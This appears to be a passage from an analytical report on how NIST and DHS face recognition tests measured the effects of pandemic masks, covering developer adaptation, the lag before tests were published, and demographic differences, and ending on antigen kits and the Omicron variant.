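The comparison excludes the mask, so two strangers don't get a higher similarity score for wearing similar masks. The developer must also scale the scores for eye regions so that a given threshold produces the same false match rate (FMR) as for whole faces. Otherwise the system's owner would need a second threshold.

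The results with low masks suggest that Idemia's software does work something like this. Its rejections rose from 48 in 10,000 without a mask to 327 with a low mask and 539 with a medium one. Xforward AI's figures were 41, 87 and 289. A visible nose helped Xforward AI's software a great deal and Idemia's much less, as expected if Idemia's ignores everything below the eyes once it has detected a mask. Pensees shows the same pattern as Idemia, with 106, 309 and 461. Asking people to pull their masks below the nose, which looked effective in the first study, is therefore a weaker remedy with software of this type.

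The better product depends on whether people are masked in the stored photographs. A border agency that compares travelers with passport pictures has little reason to choose Idemia's algorithm for its stability, since Deepglint's rejected fewer than half as many people in the medium mask. That stability is a strong reason to choose Idemia's for an airport that stores pictures of masked passengers. NIST also warned that a stranger could unlock a phone far more easily if the owner had worn a mask in the saved picture. For many operators the easiest solution is to make people uncover their faces once, when the system takes the picture it will store. They could instead raise the threshold for pairs of masked faces, but this would cause more false rejections, and the system would have to detect which faces were masked.

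### Whether developers adapted to masks

Ngan and colleagues wrote that the new scores gave evidence that a number of developers had adapted to masks, but that they had no information on whether any particular algorithm was designed for them. Developers did not have to tell NIST whether theirs was. Some companies had announced products for masked faces, but an announcement is weak evidence about what is in the software.

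The median could have improved for other reasons. Face recognition was improving anyway, and a better algorithm tends to do better on masked faces even if its developer never thought about masks. The group of developers had also changed, with about half of the new algorithms coming from developers that had no older algorithm in the tables. If these newcomers were unusually good, the median would have fallen without any developer improving its product.

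NIST's tables allow a check of the second possibility because they include both old and new algorithms from 32 developers. Among these developers, the median rejection rate with the medium mask fell from about 42% to 17%. The newcomers' median was about 39%, almost as bad as that of the old algorithms. The change in entrants therefore made progress look smaller, not larger, and the returning developers improved much more than the overall median suggests.

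General progress explains some of this improvement. The same 32 developers lowered their median rejection rate on unmasked faces from about 1.2% to 0.8%, a fall of roughly a third. But the fall on masked faces was about 60%. The individual results, given here as rejections in 10,000 with no mask and with the medium light-blue one, differ a great deal:

| Developer | No mask, old | No mask, new | Masked, old | Masked, new |
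|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 111 | 48 | 6,469 | 539 |
| Fujitsu | 180 | 78 | 5,052 | 427 |
| Tevian | 61 | 38 | 5,044 | 547 |
| Dahua | 38 | 34 | 1,784 | 660 |
| Neurotechnology | 100 | 51 | 3,450 | 1,768 |
| Tech5 | 45 | 37 | 839 | 941 |

Neurotechnology halved its errors on both masked and unmasked faces, so general improvement is enough to explain its better score on masks. Tech5 improved on unmasked faces and got slightly worse on masked ones. Idemia, Fujitsu and Tevian reduced their errors four to six times as much on masked faces as on unmasked ones. That would be hard to do without working on masks or something very similar, such as faces behind scarves.

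Dahua probably made a narrower change. Its template failures, which had affected 12.6% of masked pictures, almost disappeared, and this could account for most of the drop in its rejections. Idemia's software failed to produce a template for 0.7% of pictures both before and after, so its whole gain must have come from better recognition of faces it could already process. Idemia's new algorithm also has the same false match rate (FMR) for every combination of masked and unmasked photographs, which ordinary progress would be unlikely to produce.

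Of the 32 returning developers, 24 had an old algorithm that worked reasonably well, rejecting fewer than 2.5% of unmasked travelers. For 18 of those 24, errors fell by a larger factor on masked faces than on unmasked ones, although in a few cases the difference was tiny. This makes fairly widespread adaptation to masks likely, but the comparison lacks a baseline, and new versions may always improve more on difficult pictures than on easy ones. NIST could have checked this by testing two pre-pandemic versions from the same developer on photographs with masks drawn on, but its tables have only one such version for each developer.

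Even where developers clearly adapted their algorithms to masks, NIST's first mask results were not necessarily the reason. Idemia submitted its new algorithm in early July 2020, before NIST had published any scores on masked faces. The company knew that NIST planned to test masks and had customers whose travelers were wearing them, but it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each of these influenced the new algorithm.

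### Mask scores after 2020

NIST opened a public leaderboard for masks in August 2020, according to Paravision (2020), and kept adding results after its two reports, but it published less analysis. In the October slides, NIST announced a third report, on one-to-many searches, for early 2021. Its program page, last updated in March 2025, still lists the November 2020 study as its report on masks and lists no later one. Scores after 2020 are recorded mainly in the accounts of vendors who quote the leaderboard.

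Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* gives a best FNMR of 0.72% with masks and 0.15% without in the March 2023 results. Its *FRTE Face Masks Effects* puts the best rates at 0.60% and 0.13% by December 2023. Neurotechnology placed third on masked faces that December, so the best masked score belonged to a competitor, and the company had no reason to make it look better than it was.

A rate of 0.60% would be a fourfold improvement on the 2.4% of 2020 if the two tests used the same settings. Neurotechnology gives the FMR as 0.0001%, whereas NIST used 0.001% in its 2020 reports. The company's figure is probably wrong. The company says on its own page that the mask test uses a different FMR from the ordinary test of visa photographs against border photographs, but lists 0.0001% for both. Its algorithm also had a lower FNMR in the unmasked part of the mask test (0.21%) than in the ordinary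 test (0.27%). Since the photographs come from the same collections, a higher FMR in the mask test would explain the gap. Biometric Update had made the same mistake with Paravision's score in 2020.

The uncertainty about which FMR NIST used has little effect on the conclusion. If NIST used one in 100,000, the scores are comparable. If it switched to one in a million, the newer algorithms achieved 0.60% under a stricter FMR, and the improvement is larger than it looks.

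A more serious uncertainty is the type of mask. Neurotechnology describes five kinds of drawn mask but does not say which one the 0.60% refers to. The natural guess is the medium, wide, light-blue mask, which NIST used for its summary charts in 2020, and that gives the fourfold improvement. If the figure is for the low mask, it should be compared with Deepglint's 0.77% in 2020, and the best software had hardly improved. Neurotechnology's own software improved greatly on either reading. Its July 2020 algorithm rejected 17.68% of travelers in the medium mask and 3.51% in the low one, and by 2023 the company's rate was 0.75%. This gain was larger than its gain on unmasked faces, from 0.51% to 0.21%. The company showed no sign of special work on masks in 2020 but seems to have done that work later.

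In November 2020, the best algorithm on unmasked border photographs, from VisionLabs, rejected 0.28% of travelers. Three years later, the best algorithm on masked faces still rejected about twice that share, perhaps 0.6%. Software for masked faces had improved a lot in absolute terms, but it remained more than three years behind software for uncovered faces, a larger gap than the estimated setback of two to three years.

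The leaderboard scores don't measure the security problem. According to Neurotechnology's 2023 description, one part of the test compared masked faces with unmasked stored photographs, and the other was the baseline without masks. Neither part compared two masked photographs. A buyer could tell from these scores that false rejections had fallen, but not whether other developers had followed Idemia and Pensees in keeping FMR constant.

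It is unclear whether NIST still runs the mask test, but it has most likely lapsed or at least become inactive. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* page lists "FRTE Face Mask Effects" as a related project under ongoing face evaluations, but a web page can easily keep a link to a project after it ends. Grother left the test out when he listed NIST's face benchmarks in June 2026, though he still named covered faces as one of the exceptions to his claim that a search with recent leading software will succeed.

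Masks have not become part of the standing one-to-one test either. When Neurotechnology reviewed that test in October 2026, NIST was reporting results for six scenarios, none of which involved masks. One scenario did compare photos in which the angle of the head's turn from the camera differed by 45 degrees or more. The best algorithm in that scenario had an FNMR of 0.24%, and the median was 3.85%. A buyer can therefore look up a current product's error rate for turned heads, but not for masked faces.

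## Tests with volunteers and records from real checkpoints

NIST's mask scores came from photographs of bare faces with masks drawn on by software. In the fall of 2020, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested face recognition systems with real masks at its Biometric Technology Rally, where 582 volunteers from 60 countries walked up to the cameras in masks they had brought from home. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate runs the rally every year as a scenario test at the Maryland Test Facility, and 2020 was the first year it included masks.

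### How the rally worked

The test imitated the self-service kiosks that departing passengers use at airports, according to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021). Each camera system had to detect a volunteer and take a usable photograph without help from staff. Volunteers used the systems both with and without a mask. DHS planned to run the matching algorithms on each camera's pictures afterwards, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS-MdTF event focuses on facial recognition of mask-wearing pandemic travelers* (2020). Volunteers therefore did not have to repeat the test for every pairing of camera and algorithm.

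The main measure was the true identification rate, the share of volunteers whom a pairing photographed and then correctly picked out from a gallery of stored pictures. DHS aimed for at least 95%.

Sources disagree about how many algorithms took part. Seffers (2020), in *DHS Test Shows Biometrics Work With Face Masks*, counts six camera systems and 10 algorithms. The Federal Laboratory Consortium and ID Tech Wire's *Innovatrics earns high marks*, which appeared after the final results, both give 13 algorithms. Ten fits the results, because six cameras and 10 algorithms make the 60 combinations DHS reported, while 13 algorithms would make 78. The other three may have dropped out or been for iris recognition, but none of these accounts explains the difference.

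### Early and final figures

According to Seffers, the median combination identified about 93% of volunteers without masks and 77% with them, while the best identified about 100% and 96%. In a line of 100 masked passengers, the median combination would leave about 23 for staff to check by hand, and the best would leave about four. The worst system identified 11% of people without masks and 4% with them, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*.

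Later results agree with these early ones. In Biometric Update's *NEC America explains top biometric accuracy finish for masked faces*, NEC says it won with a rate of 95.9% on masked volunteers. It also says it beat the median by 19 percent, which gives a median of 77% if it meant percentage points. In August 2021, Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* still gave medians of 93% and 77%.

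The "about 100%" figure is slightly high. NEC's best entry without masks scored 99.3%, or 99.8% excluding people the camera failed to photograph. NEC entered at least two algorithms, and different ones led with and without masks. The fall from 100% to 96% therefore compares two different algorithms and does not show how much masks lowered the score of either one.

The 96% was also exceptional. The runner-up on masked faces, Rank One Computing, scored 91.9%, according to ID Tech Wire's *ROC celebrates strong performance with masked faces*. Rank One said its algorithm was the only one to exceed 90% with two cameras. If so, NEC's winning algorithm exceeded 90% with only one of the six cameras, and an agency that paired it with any other would have failed to identify at least one masked traveler in ten. DHS's suggestion that organizations could let people keep their masks on was reasonable for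 the best pairing, but not for most others.

### When the camera takes no photo

A kiosk can fail to identify someone because it never gets a usable photograph or because the software fails to match the one it gets. In the 2020 rally, cameras failed to take a photo at a median rate of 6% without masks and 14% with them, according to Defense Daily (2022). Biometric Update adds that with masks the algorithm could not find the face in another 1% of cases.

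In the median results, 23 of 100 masked volunteers went unidentified. The camera took no photo of about 14 of them, the software found no face in the photo of one more, and the remaining eight or so were matching failures. Without masks, seven went unidentified, about six because the camera took no photo and about one because matching failed. This breakdown is rough because medians of different quantities do not add up exactly, but masks seem to have caused about as many new failures at the camera as in the matching software.

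NIST's test could not include these camera failures, because NIST drew its masks on photographs that cameras had already taken.

On a video call during an AFCEA event, Arun Vemury, who directs DHS's biometric testing center, showed how covering a face can stop software from detecting it. His conferencing software replaced everything except his face with a background image. When he covered his face with a sheet of paper, the software stopped recognizing it and blanked it out too. Kiosk cameras also need to detect a face before they take a picture. Yevgeniy Sirotin, the test facility's technical director, said at the event that a mask disrupts the contrasts around the face, especially a bright white mask on darker skin.

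The one iris system in the rally collected an image from 80% of people without masks but from about two-thirds of people with them, even though masks leave the eyes uncovered.

In the best pairing of camera and algorithm, the camera caused most of the remaining failures. NEC's algorithm identified 98.7% of the masked volunteers the camera captured and 95.9% of all masked volunteers, so the camera missed nearly 3% of people and the software failed on just over 1%. An agency with this system would gain more from better lighting or a second attempt at the photograph than from a better algorithm.

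A later DHS-funded experiment shows how tests on stored photographs can miss such faults, even when people aren't wearing masks. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of two kiosks with 624 volunteers. The first kiosk failed to get an acceptable picture of two people. The second, which used an old face detector from OpenCV, a free software library, failed with 44. When the researchers ran a detector of this type on other pictures of the volunteers, it missed 0.3% of the faces in careful portraits and 8.4% in pictures from the better kiosk.

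### Differences by race and skin tone

The rally provided some of the evidence on demographic groups that NIST had put off gathering. Without masks, 22 of the 60 combinations reached the 95% standard for volunteers who identified as Black or African American, and 32 reached it for those who identified as white. With masks, even the top systems fell short of 95% for Black volunteers but reached it for white volunteers and other groups.

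Masks widened the gap in both capturing and matching pictures, according to Biometric Update's *Practical problems in biometric fairness, coming ISO standard explored in EAB webinar*, a report on a March 2021 talk by Sirotin. Sirotin concluded that a change in operating conditions can make a previously fair system unfair. A buyer who had checked a product for equal performance in 2019 would have needed to recheck it when travelers started wearing masks.

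These counts measure how many systems passed, not how far apart the groups were. A system that identified 95.1% of white volunteers and 94.9% of Black volunteers would pass for one group and fail for the other. Chance also affects the scores. In a group of 200 volunteers, for example, a system with a true rate of 95% could easily score from 92% to 98%. The same people also used all the cameras, so a few who were hard to photograph could lower the scores of many combinations at once. But chance is a less convincing explanation for a gap that widened at both stages when the same volunteers put on masks.

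Skin tone seems to explain more of the difference than race does. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) studied 148 combinations of camera and algorithm from the 2019 and 2020 rallies. For each one, they identified the set of personal characteristics that best predicted how strongly a volunteer's new picture matched the stored one. The set included the lightness of the face for 61% of the combinations. It included race for only 6%, and always together with lightness. This is probably because a camera responds to the light a face reflects. Operators can therefore reduce some of the disparity with better lighting or a different camera.

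Cook and colleagues found the same pattern in failures to detect a face. They estimated that, with other characteristics held equal, the OpenCV detector would miss 24% of people with the darkest skin in their sample and 0.3% of those with the lightest. For the detector in Dlib, the toolkit NIST had used to place its drawn masks, the estimates were 5.9% and 0.3%. NIST used a cruder backup method when Dlib missed a face, probably more often for people with dark skin. Anyone who breaks down results on drawn masks by skin tone should check whether the masks fit equally well.

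The rally's published results by race answer only part of the question NIST had deferred. They cover people the system should have recognized, but do not show whether masks made the software more likely to confuse two strangers from the same group.

### The 2021 rally

DHS repeated the test in the fall of 2021 with 601 volunteers, five camera systems and 10 algorithms. The 50 combinations identified an average of 95% of people without masks and 86% with them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022). The article compares the 86% average with a median of 77% from the year before. The improvement is probably still real, because a few very bad systems lower an average more than a median. The 2021 median was therefore probably at least 86%. Vemury also told Defense Daily that the median had improved for both cameras and algorithms.

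Vemury said companies had only about two months in 2020 to adjust their products to masks. The extra year probably helped, but the effect of better software is harder to separate from other changes in the rally than in NIST's tests, because the rally's volunteers and mix of products also changed from one year to the next.

Cameras were still the main weakness, as three-quarters of all errors occurred at capture. Improving cameras was therefore more promising than improving the matching software, although NIST's leaderboard ranked only the software.

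The average identification rate was 93% for people with darker skin and 97% for people with lighter skin. These figures average 95%, the overall rate without masks, so they probably come from unmasked volunteers. If so, they cannot be used to tell whether the gap had narrowed among masked people. The best system made no errors on people with dark skin, so the disparity was avoidable.

### Real and drawn masks on the same people

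The rally used real masks and NIST used drawn ones, but the two tests differed in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show how well a drawn mask simulates a real one. Some smaller academic studies compared both kinds on the same people.

The first study in this work, *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance* (Damer, Grebe and colleagues, 2020), used only real masks. Twenty-four people recorded themselves at home on three days, with and without their own masks. The researchers ran two academic algorithms, ArcFace and SphereFace, and a commercial product from Neurotechnology on the recordings. With masks, ArcFace's equal error rate rose from zero to 4.4%, while the Neurotechnology product's stayed at about 0.2%.

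Masks still affected Neurotechnology's product. Its average score for two pictures of the same person fell from 111 to 69, while the average for strangers stayed near 2. The mask greatly reduced the safety margin, but 24 people were too few to show the consequences. In NIST's far larger and stricter test, software from the same company rejected about a third of genuine travelers in the medium mask.

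In the home recordings, turning on a room light raised the share of masked pictures in which the software could not extract a face, from 3.8% to 5.8% for the academic algorithms and from 2.5% to 3.5% for Neurotechnology's. Damer and colleagues suspected the cause was reflections and shadows, which NIST's flat patches of color did not have.

*Masked Face Recognition*, the group's later comparison of real and drawn masks on 48 people, gives results for four algorithms at two settings, the equal error rate and a threshold that lets through one stranger in 1,000:

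| Algorithm | Equal error rate, drawn masks | Equal error rate, real masks | False non-matches at the stricter setting, drawn masks | False non-matches at the stricter setting, real masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| ArcFace | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| VGGFace | 7.7% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 67.8% |
| SphereFace | 15.4% | 15.6% | 46.3% | 79.2% |

All four algorithms had higher equal error rates on real masks than on drawn ones, but the increase was almost nothing for SphereFace, while VGGFace's rate more than doubled. At the stricter setting, ArcFace did slightly better on real masks than on drawn ones. No single correction factor could convert a score on drawn masks into one for real masks.

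Lighting may account for part of the gap. Half of the real-mask pictures came from recordings with the room light on, but the researchers drew masks only on pictures taken with it off. In the 2020 study, ArcFace's equal error rate with real masks was 3.2% without the light and 5.5% with it. The comparison in *Masked Face Recognition* therefore mixes the effects of real fabric and lighting, which probably makes drawn masks seem like an easier test for ArcFace than they are.

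Ritchie and colleagues found an error in the same direction with different people and a different drawing program. They collected photographs from 60 people and tested four algorithms, all of which were worse at telling people apart in real masks than in drawn ones. The real masks covered 48% of the face on average and the drawn ones 39%, but in a companion experiment with human observers, the amount a mask covered did not predict how often people made mistakes. The researchers suspected that fabric texture and uneven fit mattered more. But their real-mask pictures were also separate photographs, while they drew the other masks onto the pictures used for the unmasked test, so differences in pose or lighting could again have contributed.

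Drawn masks probably make the problem look smaller than it is, but these studies are too small and their results too mixed to show by how much.

The evidence on ranking is somewhat better. Ritchie and colleagues found that the algorithms ranked in the same order with both kinds of mask. In the German study, Neurotechnology came first and ArcFace second in every column, but the two weakest algorithms changed places between drawn and real masks at both settings. NIST's drawn masks were therefore probably good enough to separate strong products from weak ones. But the leading academic algorithms were so far ahead that almost any test would have put them first, so the studies offer little support for relying on small differences, such as the one between 2.4% and 2.8% at the top of NIST's list.

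When the software rejects a traveler, an officer checks the face by hand, and people also make more mistakes if the mask stays on. Ritchie and colleagues tested ordinary observers and unusually skilled face recognizers. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 89% on bare faces to 83% with drawn masks and 81% with real ones.

### Why the NIST and DHS rates differ

The table sets NIST's second mask study beside the 2020 rally. The error rates for NIST are for the medium, light-blue mask.

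| | NIST, November 2020 | DHS rally, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 152 algorithms | 60 pairings of camera and algorithm |
| Pictures | 6.2 million stored photographs | New pictures of 582 volunteers |
| Masks | Drawn by software | Volunteers' own |
| Task | Compare two photographs | Pick a person from a gallery |
| Counts people the camera missed | No | Yes |
| Median failure rate with masks | About 40% for older algorithms, 28% for newer ones | About 23% |
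| Lowest failure rate with masks | 2.4% | 4.1% |

DHS's median failure rate is lower than NIST's, even though DHS used real masks and counted camera failures. Its lowest rate is higher than NIST's, but falls to 1.3% without the camera failures. Several other differences favored the DHS rally, so these results do not mean that real masks are easier than drawn ones.

NIST set its threshold to allow only one false match in 100,000. DHS's headline figures come without a false match rate, so a reader cannot tell how strict the rally's systems were. NIST used border photographs that often fell short of image-capture standards, while the rally's kiosks photographed volunteers in a controlled hall. NIST also accepted algorithms from anyone, including some that failed on most masked faces, and DHS tested only 10.

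Rank One's results show how much these conditions matter. In NIST's tests, its two algorithms rejected 34.5% and 54.5% of travelers in the medium mask. At the rally, Rank One came second, with 8.1% of masked volunteers unidentified, including those the camera missed. The company may have entered a different version, but the gap could also come from a looser threshold and better pictures. A buyer who ruled out Rank One because of its NIST score might have missed one of the better products for an airport kiosk. The same product might do worse than it did at the rally if it were used at a border post with poor cameras and a strict threshold.

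The increases caused by masks are also hard to compare. The median algorithm in NIST's tests made 20 to 28 times as many errors with the medium mask, while failures at the rally roughly tripled, from 7% to 23%. Camera failures had already made the rally's failure rate high without masks, so any given increase was a smaller multiple of that rate.

A fair comparison would run the same algorithms at the same threshold on pictures of the volunteers in real masks and on their bare-faced pictures with masks drawn on. NIST and DHS had the material for this, and the Federal Laboratory Consortium reported in December 2020 that the two agencies were working together to cross-check their results. Outsiders could not easily make this comparison, because DHS published the rally results under code names and a reader can identify a product only if its maker chooses to reveal the name.

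In testimony to Maryland legislators, the Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory, which runs the rallies, recommended that buyers draw up a shortlist from NIST's scores and then run a scenario test with pictures and people like those they expect in use (IDSL, 2022). The laboratory has an interest in promoting scenario tests, but Rank One's results support its advice.

### Records from working checkpoints

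Neither NIST nor the rally measured masked travelers at a real checkpoint, and figures that sound like checkpoint records can come from tests with volunteers. A DHS report of January 2025 stated that face recognition worked more than 99% of the time, on average, in fully operational systems such as airport identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. But Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) explains that the evidence for the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) identity-check machines, which were in real use, came from scenario tests in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers rather than ordinary travelers. Tests from those years also provide little evidence of how the systems of 2020 coped with masks.

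The same DHS report shows that results for one airport system do not apply to another. A prototype for TSA PreCheck, a faster security lane for approved travelers, captured faces only 88% to 97% of the time, and less often for volunteers with darker skin, according to MeriTalk. Systems already in service can also perform poorly. Both kiosks that Cook and colleagues tested were in limited use, and one failed on 7% of volunteers.

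Operational tests are rare because they are hard to carry out, according to IDSL. Its staff visit the site, record how the system is set up and watch how people use it. The laboratory can then analyze the system's records. But errors are difficult to trace to their causes because nobody controls the crowd or the light. It is also hard to collect accurate information about people's age, gender and race in a busy terminal.

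A simpler record of mask failures would still have been useful. An airport would only have had to note which passengers wore masks and count how many of them the gate sent to an agent. Nearly all travelers are who they say they are, so the share sent to an agent is a fair estimate of the gate's false rejection rate for masked passengers. This method could not measure false matches.

Only records of this kind could show how well the volunteer tests predicted real performance. IDSL reports that its scenario tests predict errors in the field, but it gives no figures for masks. Volunteers had agreed to follow instructions and had no flight to catch. Real passengers may rush past the camera, which would lower the success rate, or pull down their masks when the gate does not open, which would raise it. An agency that knew only the rally's median of 77% could not tell whether to plan for more or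 fewer than 23 manual checks per 100 masked passengers.

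## How long the new tests took

Test lag is the time between a change in conditions of use and the first published test that reflects it. During this period, an agency that matched masked travelers in 2020 had no independent error rate to rely on. Counting from March 15, 2020, NIST took 134 days to publish its first mask report (July 27) and 260 days to publish its report on newer algorithms (November 30). DHS took 295 days to release its first results with real masks (January 4, 2021).

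March 15 is only a convenient starting point. Ngan and colleagues counted algorithms as pre-pandemic if developers had submitted them before mid-March, but their list includes two from March 18. Masks also spread at different times in different places, and were common in much of East Asia by February. In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings in public on April 3, New York State ordered people to wear them from mid-April, and the large airlines began to require them in May. NIST's lag was 115 days if counted from the CDC's recommendation, but closer to six months for an airport in Hong Kong.

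| Date | Event | Days after March 15, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| March 18, 2020 | NIST receives the last of the "pre-pandemic" algorithms | 3 |
| March 25 | NIST announces that the test is closed to new submissions | 10 |
| April 3 | CDC recommends face coverings in public | 19 |
| June 24 | NIST reopens the one-to-one test | 101 |
| July 27 | NIST reports on old algorithms with drawn masks | 134 |
| September and October | Volunteers in real masks attend the DHS rally | 170 to 230 |
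| November 30 | NIST reports on new algorithms with drawn masks | 260 |
| January 4, 2021 | DHS releases early rally results | 295 |
| February 1, 2021 | A federal order requires masks on public transport | 323 |
| August 2021 | The trade press reports the rally's results by race | More than 500 |

The table omits NIST's notice to developers about the mask study because Ngan and colleagues give no date for it. NIST had described its plan on its website by June 24, according to Privacy International's *NIST develops dataset of synthetically masked faces to test facial recognition algorithms*. That summary's figures of 18 million images of 8 million people match NIST's earlier study of demographic differences, not the mask study.

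### Noticing the change

New Atlas reported that in March 2020 a Chinese face recognition start-up announced it had already upgraded its systems to work with masked faces. In Biometric Update's April 2020 interview, *NIST's Patrick Grother on bias, biometrics evolution*, Grother gave the question of whether a mask over the mouth undermines face recognition "to any great extent" as an example of what NIST was trying to measure. Biometric Update noted that companies had recently made many more claims about masks than there had been tests.

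Noticing therefore took about a month at most. Buyers then spent another three months with vendors' announcements and little else.

### What NIST had ready

After noticing a change, a tester has to get data, get systems to test, run the test and publish the results. The three mask tests differed greatly in which steps took time.

| Step | Old algorithms, drawn masks | New algorithms, drawn masks | DHS rally, real masks |
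|---|---|---|---|
| Getting data | Photographs in use since 2018 | The same photographs | 10 days of testing with 582 volunteers |
| Getting systems | In hand by March 18 | Submitted from June 24 to November 5 | Companies had about two months to adapt |
| Running the test | Probably June and July | At most 25 days for the last submission | September and October, then matching |
| Publishing | July 27 | Leaderboard from August, report on November 30 | First results on January 4, 2021 |

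For the first report, NIST had done the slowest work years earlier. It already had millions of border photographs with reliable identities, and it had the software in a form it could run without help. Developers deliver each algorithm as a compiled library for a particular version of Linux, and NIST links the library to its own test program. A validation package lets both sides check beforehand that the software gives the same output on NIST's machines as on the developer's. NIST could therefore run 89 products on a new kind of picture without asking any developer to change anything.

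Running them still took a lot of computing. At the time, NIST allowed each algorithm one second to process a picture. At that speed, a single processor would need about 60 days to process 5.2 million masked pictures with one algorithm, and almost 15 years with all 89. Each additional mask shape or color would add the same amount of time. NIST spreads the work over many machines, and many algorithms are faster than the limit, but the amount of computing required still helps explain why the tables have so many gaps.

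NIST was probably not running the mask test for a long stretch of the 134 days. Ngan and colleagues left out algorithms that had expired before June 2020, which suggests that they settled the list in June or later. The pages of their report are time-stamped July 24, three days before publication. If the main runs took place in June and July, about half of the 134 days had passed before they began.

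A likely reason is that the pandemic, which had made the old scores unreliable, also kept testers away from their equipment. It had delayed NIST's plans for biometric testing, Biometric Update reported in April. In an undated message to developers in NIST's separate fingerprint tests, a staff member who signs as Greg wrote that management had restricted the campus to mission-critical work. Fingerprint tests did not qualify, so NIST could not run them. By early June they were resuming with a queue of submissions to clear, according to a message from Greg (2020). The face test reopened about two weeks later. NIST's face team may have had better remote access than the fingerprint team, so the fingerprint delay is only suggestive evidence of what held up the face test.

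A planned closure can also delay new tests. NIST's computer upgrade kept its face tests closed until September 8, 2025, according to Biometric Update. If conditions had changed suddenly that summer, any new face test would have had to wait.

### Waiting for new algorithms

NIST could not have reported in the spring on software designed for masks, because it had closed the test to new submissions. The tables in the second report list no algorithm submitted between March 18 and June 24, a gap of 98 days.

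Developers submitted three new algorithms on the day the test reopened and 19 within two weeks, according to the submission dates that Ngan and colleagues list. The total reached 30 by the end of July, 47 by the end of August and 58 by the end of September. Some of the early algorithms were already good, with four of the first 19 rejecting fewer than 10% of travelers in the medium light-blue mask.

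One of those four was Idemia's much improved version, which NIST received on July 6. NIST already had it when it announced three weeks later that even the best software had great difficulty with masks. The new version's results would have given any agency using Idemia's older version a much more hopeful picture. NIST did say in the announcement that it had tested only pre-pandemic software and would test newer products later that summer.

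Once NIST had the masked pictures and a working procedure, it could test another algorithm and publish the result within 25 days. Rank One Computing submitted its last entry on November 5, and the entry's scores appeared in the November 30 report. The second report took longer mostly because NIST collected submissions over several months and wrote them up together.

NIST partly avoided this delay with its leaderboard, which gave interim scores from August. Biometric Update's *NIST face biometrics accuracy update shows same top vendors* describes one update, in which a new algorithm from Xforward AI had already reached third place. Companies and buyers who followed the leaderboard could see progress well before November 30. But the leaderboard did not show that false matches rise when both photographs show masked faces, a result that needed separate runs and some explanation.

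NIST's own rules can also slow testing. Developers may submit to the one-to-one test only once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), which NIST last updated in 2025. If the same limit applied in 2020, a company that entered its ordinary upgrade in late June could not enter a version for masks until late October. Rank One's two entries came 132 days apart, which fits such a limit. The limit is sensible in normal times because it keeps the workload manageable, but after a sudden change a tester could waive it for software that addresses the new conditions.

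### Waiting for real masks

Nobody had millions of stored photographs of people in real masks. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition retools for masked faces* (2020) mentions a smaller collection from Wuhan University, released that April, with 5,000 masked images of 525 people. But 525 people, like the volunteers in a scenario test, are too few for measuring rare false matches. The collection was also public, so developers could have trained their software on it. NIST needed a larger collection that developers had never seen, so it drew masks on its own photographs.

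DHS got its real masks from volunteers at its rally. The first phase took place in September and October, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Technology Rally early findings suggest improved recognition of mask wearers*. Testing with people took 10 days, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers* (2021). DHS released the first details, such as the number of products, in December and the first accuracy figures on January 4.

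Even if the last volunteer came on October 31, more than two months passed between the end of testing and those figures. Recruiting and photographing volunteers made the test expensive, but it doesn't account for all of the delay. Computing can't explain much of the two-month gap, since running 10 algorithms on pictures of 582 people is a tiny job compared with NIST's. Analysis and internal review probably took most of that time.

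The results by race took much longer. Sirotin described the widening gap in a talk in March 2021, but the number of systems that met the 95% standard for each group did not reach the trade press until August, when Biometric Update reported it a month before the next rally. DHS needed no new volunteers for this analysis, because the people in the 2020 rally had already stated their race.

Whether these dates were too late depends on how long people kept wearing masks. The federal mask order for public transport took effect four weeks after the rally's first results and lasted until a court struck it down in April 2022. The first results were therefore early enough to be useful, and even the results by race came out eight months before the order ended. In a shorter emergency, both would have come too late.

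### The one-to-many report

NIST seems never to have published its planned report on searching a database with photos of masked faces. In July 2020, Route Fifty reported that the next study would cover these searches as well as one-to-one matching, but the November study left the searches out. By then, Ngan and colleagues had moved them to a separate report due in early 2021. By December 1, NIST was promising them only in "a later round", with no date.

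The report isn't on NIST's program page, but that is weak evidence by itself because parts of the page are badly out of date. It still describes the 2018 search test as upcoming. However, the report would now be more than five years late, and neither the vendors' accounts nor Grother's 2026 talk mentions it. NIST kept the one-to-one mask test going, and it had drawn 263 submissions by December 2023, according to Neurotechnology. Adding scores to an existing table takes much less staff time than designing and explaining a new study, which may be why only the one-to-one test continued.

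The omission mattered for airports. Grother told Biometric Update in April 2020 that government customers were increasingly interested in one-to-many matching, so that cooperative passengers could pass airport checks without showing documents. The DHS rally's headline results did not include a false match rate, so airports had no published figure from either agency for how often a masked passenger would match somebody else on the flight.

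### Antigen kits and the Omicron variant

Another US program faced a sudden shift in November 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized antigen kits, the rapid COVID-19 tests that people use at home, based on studies of earlier variants. The kits detect a viral protein in a nasal swab, usually within about 15 minutes. A kit's sensitivity is the share of infected people it correctly identifies, so a fall in sensitivity resembles a rise in a face algorithm's false non-match rate. On November 26, the World Health Organization named a new variant, Omicron, which had an unusually large number of mutations. Most of these affected the spike protein, while most kits detect the nucleocapsid protein. But the nucleocapsid protein had mutations too, and nobody could be sure that the kits would still work as well.

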